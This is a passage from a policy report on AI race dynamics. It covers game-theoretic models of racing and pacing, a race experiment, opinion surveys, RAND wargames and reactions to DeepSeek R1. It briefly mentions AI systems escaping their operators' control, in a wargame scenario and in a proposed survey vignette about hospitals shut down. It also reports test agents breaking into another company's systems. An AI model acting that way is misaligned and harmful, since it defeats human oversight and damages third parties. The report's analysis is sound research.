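The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10 and more than 99 per cent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. If states discover that they are close, they cut corners, because sacrificing a little safety may decide the race. If they discover that they are far apart, they compete less, because the follower has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing. Which effect is larger depends on m. With μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. When luck matters a lot, states have little reason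 to sacrifice safety even against a close rival.

News that a rival is close therefore makes a race more dangerous, especially late in the race, when researchers know what remains to be done, but news of a large gap in either direction should calm it.

The news may also change how decisive the competitors think the race is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries kept publishing important results about fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States then raised its spending on the bomb project, which reached 0.4 per cent of national income in 1944. A rival's successful test could have a similar effect by removing doubt about whether the technology can work.

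Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races, including two from 1957. They class the space race as a public race between close rivals and the missile race as a private race with a large gap, and rate the risk as high in both. These examples are weaker than the mathematics. The Soviet achievements in both races relied on the same rocket, so the size of the gap depends on which achievement one counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that Moscow might have prevented the American missile buildup by proving that it was ahead. But Moscow was not ahead, and the United States continued its buildup after learning this, whereas in the model a leader with a secure lead becomes more careful. The examples also use "risk" loosely. In the model it refers to an accident caused by neglecting safety, but the main danger of the missile buildup was war.

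Their example of countries without nuclear weapons fits better. Argentina and Brazil had some of the skills needed to build a bomb, but everyone could see how far behind the nuclear powers they were, and neither tried to catch up.

Whether a wide gap calms a race depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the model showed that a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter enemy that learns it is far behind may gamble on an unsafe system instead of giving up.

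In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race becomes safer or stays the same when states on average consider a disaster worse. They were comparing democracies with autocracies, assuming that democracies care more about casualties, but a frightening accident could change how bad any state considers a disaster. The response would be weaker if the accident alarmed only one side, because a careful state chooses less safety against a careless rival than against another careful one.

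### Racing and pacing

In both of these models, the competitors choose only once. Real competitors can watch each other and change speed, so each might hold back because the other does. Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. They ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government making them.

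Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no hazard while the frontier, the capability of the leading firm, is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

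Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. Firms that race always go at full speed, while pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can keep up with. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at speed g. If they are level with each other but somewhat above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it draws level, while the leader decides whether to wait.

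A follower's sprint is therefore part of the cooperative pattern. A follower that speeds up after a revelation might be starting an endless race or catching up before it settles to a safe pace, and its speed alone would not show which. The leader's response matters more. The leader may accept losing its lead if safety lags only slightly, but it prefers to keep going if safety lags far behind.

### A worked example

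The formulas become simple if the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose time is in years, α − β = 0.10, r = 0.15 and g = 0.5, and both firms start at the threshold, each earning 1 a year.

If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.10 a year, while discounting (0.15) and the risk of disaster (λ) reduce the value of future profits. The expected value to each firm is 1/(0.15 + λ − 0.10), or 1/(0.05 + λ). If both pace, profits grow at half the rate, 0.05, but there is no risk of disaster, so the value to each firm is 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10.

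The last column of the table also needs α itself, here set at 0.20, which makes β equal to 0.10.

| Hazard λ | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Racing |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

Racing and pacing have equal value at λ = 0.05, which is (1 − g)(α − β). When both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety, each firm's profit growth falls by that amount, so they gain from slowing together only if the hazard they avoid is at least as large. Below this level, pacing can't last because either firm can race and be sure of at least the racing value, whatever the other does.

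The middle columns give the values to each firm if both race and if both pace. These values show which outcome the firms would jointly prefer, but neither firm can bring it about alone. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is 0.10 in the example. Against a rival that always races, a leader gains by slowing down, at least briefly, only if the hazard is above 0.10. When the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.10, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both pace. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but it races if it expects the other to race.

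Firms can get stuck in a race they both dislike in the range from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it grows with β, the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm. This harm is the commercial version of the loss that worried the Joint Chiefs. If β were zero, the range would disappear and the firms would pace whenever they both preferred to.

Suppose an accident leads both firms to raise their estimate of the hazard from 0.02. If the new estimate is 0.04, racing is still worth 11.1 and nothing changes. At 0.08, pacing becomes possible but not certain, and each firm needs some reason to expect it of the other. At 0.12, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

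This use of the model is an interpretation, not a result that Fudenberg and Koh prove. The firms in their model know the hazard from the start and never revise their estimate of it. The only disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so there is no smaller accident to learn from. An accident might also speed up safety research. If that raised g from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing would be worth 14.3 to each firm and would become possible at a hazard of only 0.02.

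An accident could also have less effect late in a race than earlier, even if the firms learned the same thing about the danger from it. At λ = 0.08, two firms that are level but above the threshold prefer pausing to racing only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. If they are further ahead of safety than that, they would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting, so both race.

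These results seem to contradict Tan's argument that the risk of a shared disaster does not slow a race, but the two rest on different assumptions about what a firm can prevent. Tan assumed that the rival will press ahead regardless, so holding back does not make anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sets the frontier, so slowing down lowers the risk for both firms. Which assumption is more realistic depends partly on how close the follower is, since slowing down adds little safety if a rival will pass the leader within weeks.

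### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often use new systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how advanced they are. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a new system begins to produce profits and risk only after a fixed lag L. Each firm sees its own progress immediately but sees its rival's only after the same lag.

Firms can still sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each advances at speed g as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and switches permanently to full speed, set at 1, once it sees a departure. But each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag L, so a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. The rival can't win back this lead by racing, and because the lead grows with the lag, a longer lag makes speeding up more tempting.

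In the worked example, with α = 0.20, the longest lag at which pacing can survive is about 2.1 years at a hazard of 0.06 and about 8.2 years at 0.08. At 0.05, where racing and pacing are worth the same, pacing doesn't survive any lag. Above the upper cutoff of 0.10, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag. The rates are made up, so the pattern matters more than the particular numbers. When firms only slightly prefer pacing, a little secrecy is enough to end it, but they can tolerate much more when the danger is plainly large.

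When firms' progress is secret, routine reports of it shorten the lag and make pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could provide such reports. But if a firm suddenly releases a system far beyond what pacing would have allowed, its rival learns that the firm has been cheating and, under the strategy that sustained pacing, must now race. The model thus gives a second reason for revelations to cause races. They can show that a competitor broke an understanding, as well as that it is close or ahead.

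Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can increase danger, whereas in this model it helps. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can use the information only to judge how much risk they must take to win. When competitors can respond to each other over time, each can also use it to make its own restraint depend on the other's.

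Faster detection does not always help, but it can in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms that can stop development but can't restart it. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from continuing. If they find out too slowly, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

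The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. In one version of the model, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, immediate stopping and an endless race are both possible. At those levels, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can worsen outcomes before it improves them, because each firm is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. In this setting, an accident can lead to restraint only if a firm believes that the technology is dangerous and that its rival will act on the same belief.

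### The prize for being first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons firms go too fast. In the model, several AI companies divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Each wants to reach very advanced AI first because arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize. Each also adds to a danger that would ruin all of them, but takes account of only part of that danger.

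In the main example of Gan's model, three racing companies complete the dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show that companies race this fast, only what would have to be true if they did.

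Without a contest, each company would accept an extra month of delay if it lowered cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by about 0.0075. At the assumed racing speed, an extra month would lower it by 0.083, roughly eleven times as much, but the companies don't slow down. Gan concludes that the prize must explain the gap. The contest explains 65 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. That share falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

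Gan's results give less reason to expect restraint after an accident than the worked example does, because an accident might make every company's estimate of the danger more accurate without changing the prize. If one company adopts the slower pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down, but not to that pace. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

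Gan also describes a case in which slowing down would increase the danger. If the hazard comes from having a capable system in use, and safety knowledge grows too slowly, a slower company is exposed to the risk for longer. The argument for restraint after an accident therefore depends on what people do with the extra time.

### What the models leave out

In all these models, each state or company is a single decision-maker with one goal, so they can't explain why Eisenhower spent more after Sputnik than he thought the country needed. A modeler could represent the political pressure on him as a larger prize for winning, but that would hide that the prize went to his opponents and not to the country. Domestic politics can also lead to restraint, as it did in Italy's nuclear referendums.

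The models also leave out blame. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms face the same hazard and know what it is. After a real accident, a company may decide that its rival was careless and that its own systems are safe. Suppose that one firm in the worked example now puts the hazard at 0.08 and the other still puts it at 0.02. The second firm believes it can guarantee itself 14.3 by racing, compared with 10 from pacing, so it races, and the accident produces no restraint even though it changed the first firm's mind. Such disagreement may be why an undisputed cause matters so much in the historical cases.

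A larger omission is that states never misread the evidence about their rivals. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states can be uncertain about each other's capabilities, but they know the range of possibilities and draw correct conclusions from what they see. Belief in a missile gap came from a wrong conclusion, which Khrushchev's boasts encouraged. Capabilities in the model are either public or private, and states cannot lie about them. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out spying and deliberate disclosure. They also assume that both sides agree on how decisive a lead would be, though they point out that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is nearly over.

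The competitors in these models choose between speed and safety, and cannot sign a treaty like the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The models are therefore relevant to whether accidents lead to restraint, but almost irrelevant to safety cooperation, because a promise to warn a neighbour would not change any competitor's speed, profits or chance of winning.

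## Experiments and opinion surveys

The formal models assume that competitors know the danger they face and respond sensibly. Experiments can test how people behave when told the danger and allowed to watch a rival. Surveys and tabletop games are less controlled, but they include voters and officials, whom the models leave out.

### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round,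 so it would last nine rounds on average. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer one. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

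The table's two middle columns show the average earnings that follow from the rules, and the last column shows what 338 participants chose from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both always play Safe | Points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

The reward for mutual recklessness was almost nine-tenths lower in the 90 per cent group than in the 10 per cent group, but the rate of unsafe play was less than eight percentage points lower. One reason may be that either player could still gain from a little recklessness. In a nine-round game at the 90 per cent maximum, a player who made a single unsafe move against a rival who stayed safe would win with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and could expect 99 points instead of 59.

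Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that their choices among a set of gambles would predict how they played the race. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was more common in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for the players' backgrounds. The three groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The stated risk may therefore not explain even the small difference that appeared.

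Exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody predicted in advance, found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, for players who were roughly level with their rival and had just played Safe themselves, the rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe move to 65 per cent. When both players had just played Safe, being a full step further behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.3.

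The evidence about falling behind is the weaker of the two, despite the paper's title. It is barely statistically significant in the fullest regression, and not significant without each player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the pattern reversed slightly.

The effect of the rival's moves is more robust but still uncertain. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which allows for some pairs playing more riskily than others throughout, it shrinks to an odds ratio of about 1.3, just short of statistical significance. This adjustment matters because two players who have both drifted into risky play will each appear to be reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as proof that one move caused the next.

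With those reservations, the experiment suggests that people in a race respond more to what a rival does than to what they are told about the danger. This need not favour racing, since participants also tended to choose Safe after a rival had done so. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on this kind of response.

But the experiment tests only part of the hypothesis. A rival's unsafe move revealed no new capability, since both players always had the same two options. A reckless winner could lose its own earnings but could not harm the loser, whereas the Chernobyl accident contaminated farmland in other countries. Because the computer drew the setbacks only after the last round, no player had to choose again after an accident. Players saw their rival's moves in every round, but during play the danger was only a number on the screen. The participants, whose average age was 28, were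 playing for a few pounds and did not have to answer to voters, generals or shareholders.

### Messages about falling behind

Other researchers have varied what people are told about a rival and left out the danger. In *Status Threat, Campaign Rhetoric, and US Foreign Policy*, Schulman (2025) asked 2,283 American adults to read about a future presidential candidate who wanted the country to improve either its technology or its military. In some versions, assigned at random, the candidate also warned of American decline.

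The warning made people more likely to take the candidate's words as a promise to spend more, although the candidate had promised nothing. The share who did so rose from 42.5 to 48.6 per cent for technology and from 49.2 to 57.3 per cent for the military. The warning had smaller effects, of two or three points, on whether people expected the candidate to succeed in raising spending.

In a second experiment, 933 people judged a leader who had campaigned on the country's technological decline. Some read that the leader had then acted, and others that the leader had done nothing and had given either no excuse or one of several. Leaders who said that technology should be a field for cooperation, not competition, did no better than those who gave no excuse. On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated leaders who had acted 41 points stronger than those who had turned to cooperation. President Lyndon Johnson,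 who had benefited from the alarm over Sputnik, made a similar shift in 1965, when he said it had been "really a mistake" to regard space exploration as a contest.

Schulman measured what people expected of leaders and how they judged them, not whether they wanted the spending themselves. *The Consequences of International Comparisons for Public Support of K–12 Education* comes closer to that question. It reports a national survey experiment in which only some respondents first answered two questions about America's international competitiveness. Those respondents rated their local schools lower but were no more interested in spending more on education. This result is a reason to doubt that talk of foreign competition alone had persuaded the public to pay for the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed within a year of Sputnik.

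*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a survey published in 2019 in which Zhang and Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race with China. All respondents first read that analysts believed an arms race was beginning. One group then read a short article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. A second group read that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

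Only the article quoting Musk changed opinion much. It led to a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The call to stay ahead had little effect, perhaps because the comparison group had also read about a race. Hawking's version described the same danger as Musk's but also had little effect, so the result does not show that warnings of danger generally change opinion more than appeals to rivalry. The survey is also old, and most respondents probably had little experience of AI systems like today's.

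In these experiments, talk of rivalry committed leaders more than it changed what the public wanted. If that holds more widely, a revelation could lead to racing even when voters do not ask for it, because politicians who have used the revelation against their opponents then have to act. Schulman partly explains Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon this way.

### Tabletop games

In a tabletop game, players act as governments or companies responding to a fictional crisis. The players often include former officials, and they can respond in ways that a choice between Safe and Unsafe does not allow.

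The exercise closest to the revelation of a rival's breakthrough is Cyber Surprise, which the research institute RAND ran six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account of the results in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, the participants played the committee of cabinet members that advises the American president in emergencies. They learned that China had an AI system that could find and repair weaknesses in software, and that American spies were rapidly losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then struck American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and disrupted Taiwan.

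Many players wanted to escalate by sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several reasoned that the United States had to "use it or lose it". This goes beyond racing because the players wanted to hold the rival back as well as catch up. President Johnson's advisers considered similar action against China's nuclear programme in 1964.

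The players did not know who was behind the attacks. The evidence pointed to Beijing, but the AI might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might have been exploiting the confusion. The scenario was thus potentially a mixed shock. Many players still argued for measures against China without waiting to learn the cause.

Other games have produced similar behaviour. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology firms competing over AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, firms generally end up racing and often neglect safety internally while stressing it to governments. Governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Two Moonshots game, in which players who saw an advantage in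 being first to reach artificial general intelligence wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Tan's argument that the prize for being first drives the race.

RAND has also begun to study attacks on a rival's AI programme directly, with a game called Breakwater. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes how RAND uses the game to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The second question is directly relevant to revelations. RAND presents its lessons from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses.

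Tabletop games are good at revealing responses that nobody had thought of, but they are weak evidence of how often governments would choose those responses. The designers decide what the players learn and when. An imaginary counterattack harms nobody, and a scenario written as an emergency encourages dramatic action. Still, not all the games end in escalation. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes 26 games about economic disruption in which players found no easy answer. They thought that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean losing ground abroad.

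### What the public says it wants

Pollsters have asked about leadership in AI and about safety rules, but usually in separate questions. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) both focus on leadership. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes surveys by the polling company Change Research in which voters had to choose between leadership and safety. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between proposals for regulating AI.

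| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | Extremely or very: 43%; somewhat: 34%; not too or not at all: 22% |
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 to 10? | 10: 37%; 6 or more: 72% |
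| RAND | The same | How concerned would you be if China became the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10? | 10: 38%; 6 or more: 72% |
| Swartz | 2,299 registered US voters, March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if they make American companies less competitive? | Majority for stricter rules |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered US voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead may pass to China? | Majority for stricter rules |
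| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 adults in seven countries, December 2025 | Which of two proposals for regulating AI do you prefer? | Safety ahead of innovation by 12 percentage points |

RAND concluded from its figures that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. Pew's figures suggest much less enthusiasm, partly because the two surveys used different scales. Someone who rated American leadership 6 out of 10 is counted in RAND's 72 per cent, but would probably have told Pew that it was "somewhat" important. Adding Pew's "somewhat" answers to the stronger ones gives 77 per cent. Both surveys indicate that most Americans would like their country to lead, but they are weaker evidence that most consider it vital.

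Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Only 12 per cent said the United States, 36 per cent said China, 18 per cent thought them about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. The groups more likely to say that China was ahead were less likely to consider American leadership important, the opposite of what one would expect if believing that one's country is behind made people want to race. Women were more likely than men to say that China was ahead (41 to 31 per cent) but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (36 to 50 per cent). Democrats and Republicans differed in the same way. These are averages for large groups that differ in many other respects, so they do not rule out an effect on individuals. But many Americans evidently think China is ahead and are not greatly troubled by it.

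Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between hypothetical proposals whose features varied at random. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either government or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. The aim mattered about four times as much as either of the other two features. People preferred safety most strongly in Britain, Germany and the United States, and only modestly in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant.

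The preference for safety was about equally strong whether the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. This is some evidence that people care about safety in military technology as well as civilian technology. International regulation was less popular in the United States and China, where it would matter most. Respondents in the United States had no clear preference between national and international rules, and those in China preferred national ones. A public can therefore want safer AI without wanting its government to negotiate with a rival.

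### Wanting both the lead and strict rules

In the March 2025 Change Research survey, majorities supported stricter rules and also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's development of AI. These views conflict only if strict rules would make the country lose its lead, and many people may not believe that. Rules about what a company may sell at home need not limit what its engineers can build. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, respondents' views on investing in military AI were almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with their views on cooperating with China, even though the questions mentioned possible downsides of each policy.

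The two majorities also seem to include many of the same people. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation also rises with age. RAND found that people more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, and in the seven-country study people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. Because these results come from different samples, they cannot show how many people hold both views, but they don't suggest that the country is divided between people who want to race and people who want regulation.

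Swartz concludes that most voters choose safety when they have to choose. That is a fair reading of the answers, but the question described losing the lead only as a possibility. A confirmed Chinese breakthrough would make that loss concrete, and a serious accident would do the same for the danger. The surveys did not measure opinion before and after either kind of shock.

The public does not decide alone. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Views also differed in 1957, when politicians and journalists were more alarmed about Sputnik than most Americans were.

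### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigns people to read about either a rival's breakthrough or an accident. A survey experiment could do so with four groups. One would read that Chinese engineers had built an AI system well ahead of any American one. Another would read that an AI system had escaped its operators' control and shut down hospitals in several countries. A third would read about a mixed shock, in which the new Chinese system had escaped and caused the shutdowns. The fourth would read unrelated technology news. The articles would need to be equally long, surprising and alarming, because otherwise the experiment would only measure the effect of reading a more frightening story.

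The questions afterwards should measure the three responses separately. Researchers could ask about extra public money for AI (racing), a limit on new systems (restraint) and a duty to warn other countries of accidents (safety cooperation), and state a cost for each. They should also ask how far ahead people think China is and how likely they think a disaster is. Under the hypothesis, revelations change policy views by changing the first belief and accidents by changing the second, so a change in policy views without a change in the matching belief would count against it. To test the role of blame, researchers could place the accident in an American laboratory for half of the readers and in a Chinese one for the rest. They could also vary whether the system was military or commercial, to separate the effect of the kind of shock from that of the kind of technology, which the historical cases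 do not allow.

Such a study would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of six percentage points, about the size of Schulman's effect for technology.

The race game could test behaviour as well as opinions. Halfway through, the experimenters could move one player's company several steps ahead in some pairs, and in others impose a setback that costs both players money. The pairs would then play on, with each player's unsafe moves putting both at risk. This would add the experience of an accident, which the original game lacked, and show whether it changes behaviour more than a stated probability did.

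Officials might still respond differently from voters or online volunteers. RAND already has a game about a rival's breakthrough and another, Robot Insurgency, about a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency after four runs. Serving officials are willing to take part in such exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which fifteen to twenty senior policymakers played cabinet members. Organisers could assign the crises to groups at random. But players in the same room persuade one another, so each game would count as a single observation, and ten games of each kind would reveal only a very large difference.

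## Reactions to AI shocks in 2025 and 2026

AI produced both a rival breakthrough and an accident within eighteen months, under the same American president and among many of the same companies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. In July 2026 AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. These two events allow a closer comparison than the nuclear shocks of 1949 and 1986 do, although some of the responses to the second were unfinished in December 2026.

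### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It did about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, which OpenAI had released in full the month before. Anyone could download R1 for free. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, far less than outsiders thought American companies were spending.

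Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January 2025. The next day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value. President Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry but said cheaper AI would be a good thing.

Barnhart had expected a breakthrough to start a race for prestige only if ordinary people could see and understand it. R1 met that condition, because DeepSeek's free app went to the top of Apple's American download chart and newspapers could compare the model's training cost with that of others. As with the missile gap, the number was misleading. It left out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that month that costs had been falling for years and that DeepSeek's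 model was roughly in line with that trend. But few Americans had expected a Chinese company to reach that point so soon.

OpenAI's response was the clearest example of racing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new reasoning model on 31 January, but it had announced the model in December and promised it for about that date. A more obvious change came in August 2025, when OpenAI published two language models for anyone to download, its first since 2019. Altman had conceded soon after R1's release that the company had been on the wrong side of history by keeping its models closed.

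### American policy before and after R1

Much of what looks like the American government's answer to DeepSeek was under way before anyone in Washington was alarmed.

| American step | Date in 2025 | Relation to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft plans to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a year | 3 January | Before R1 |
| Biden administration issues a rule on chip exports worldwide | 13 January | Before R1 |
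| OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, up to $500 billion of data centres | 21 January | A day after R1, but long in preparation |
| Trump signs Executive Order 14179, to remove barriers to American AI | 23 January | Before the market panic |
| Government requires licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April | After members of Congress had cited DeepSeek |
| Government withdraws the Biden chip rule | May | After, but on the ground that the rule burdened American companies |
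| White House publishes *America's AI Action Plan* | 23 July | The January order had asked for it |

R1 had little to do with the investment or the deregulation. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order on AI safety, and Stargate was too large a project to have been arranged in a day.

Export controls are the policy that DeepSeek's R1 model is most likely to have affected. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, complained that DeepSeek had built its model with American chips. Senators from both parties asked for a ban on the H20, and in April the House committee on China published a report on DeepSeek that called for tighter controls. The government began requiring a licence for H20 sales to China the same month. Officials in the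 previous administration had already considered restricting the chip, so R1 probably hastened the decision rather than prompting it, much as the Soviet test hastened the expansion of bomb production in 1949.

The effect was also brief. In July 2025 the administration said it would again allow H20 sales to China, and it later approved the more powerful H200. Nvidia could still sell the H200 there under licence in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The administration is unlikely to have concluded from R1 that it must keep chips from China, since it approved the sale of better ones a year later.

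Export controls slow a rival without speeding up domestic work, so they also don't fit the definition of racing used so far. They are closer to the sabotage that players proposed in RAND's games, though far milder.

People drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's R1 model. Critics of export controls took it as proof that the controls had failed, whereas Amodei argued that they now mattered more. In March, OpenAI cited DeepSeek in a submission to the White House that asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted works, both of which it had wanted before R1's release. Each group used R1 to argue for a policy it already favored, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

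### The view from Beijing

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic surprised China by announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its products in September 2025, so Chinese engineers had to judge Mythos largely from what Anthropic and its partners published.

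If revelations lead to racing, China should have sped up after Mythos. An effect is hard to detect, because Chinese companies were already releasing models every few months and the government had adopted a national plan, "AI Plus", in August 2025 to spread the technology through the economy. In May, weeks after Mythos, Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on reporting by the South China Morning Post. The timing alone does not show that Mythos prompted the faster work, and such a law may promote the industry as well as limit it.

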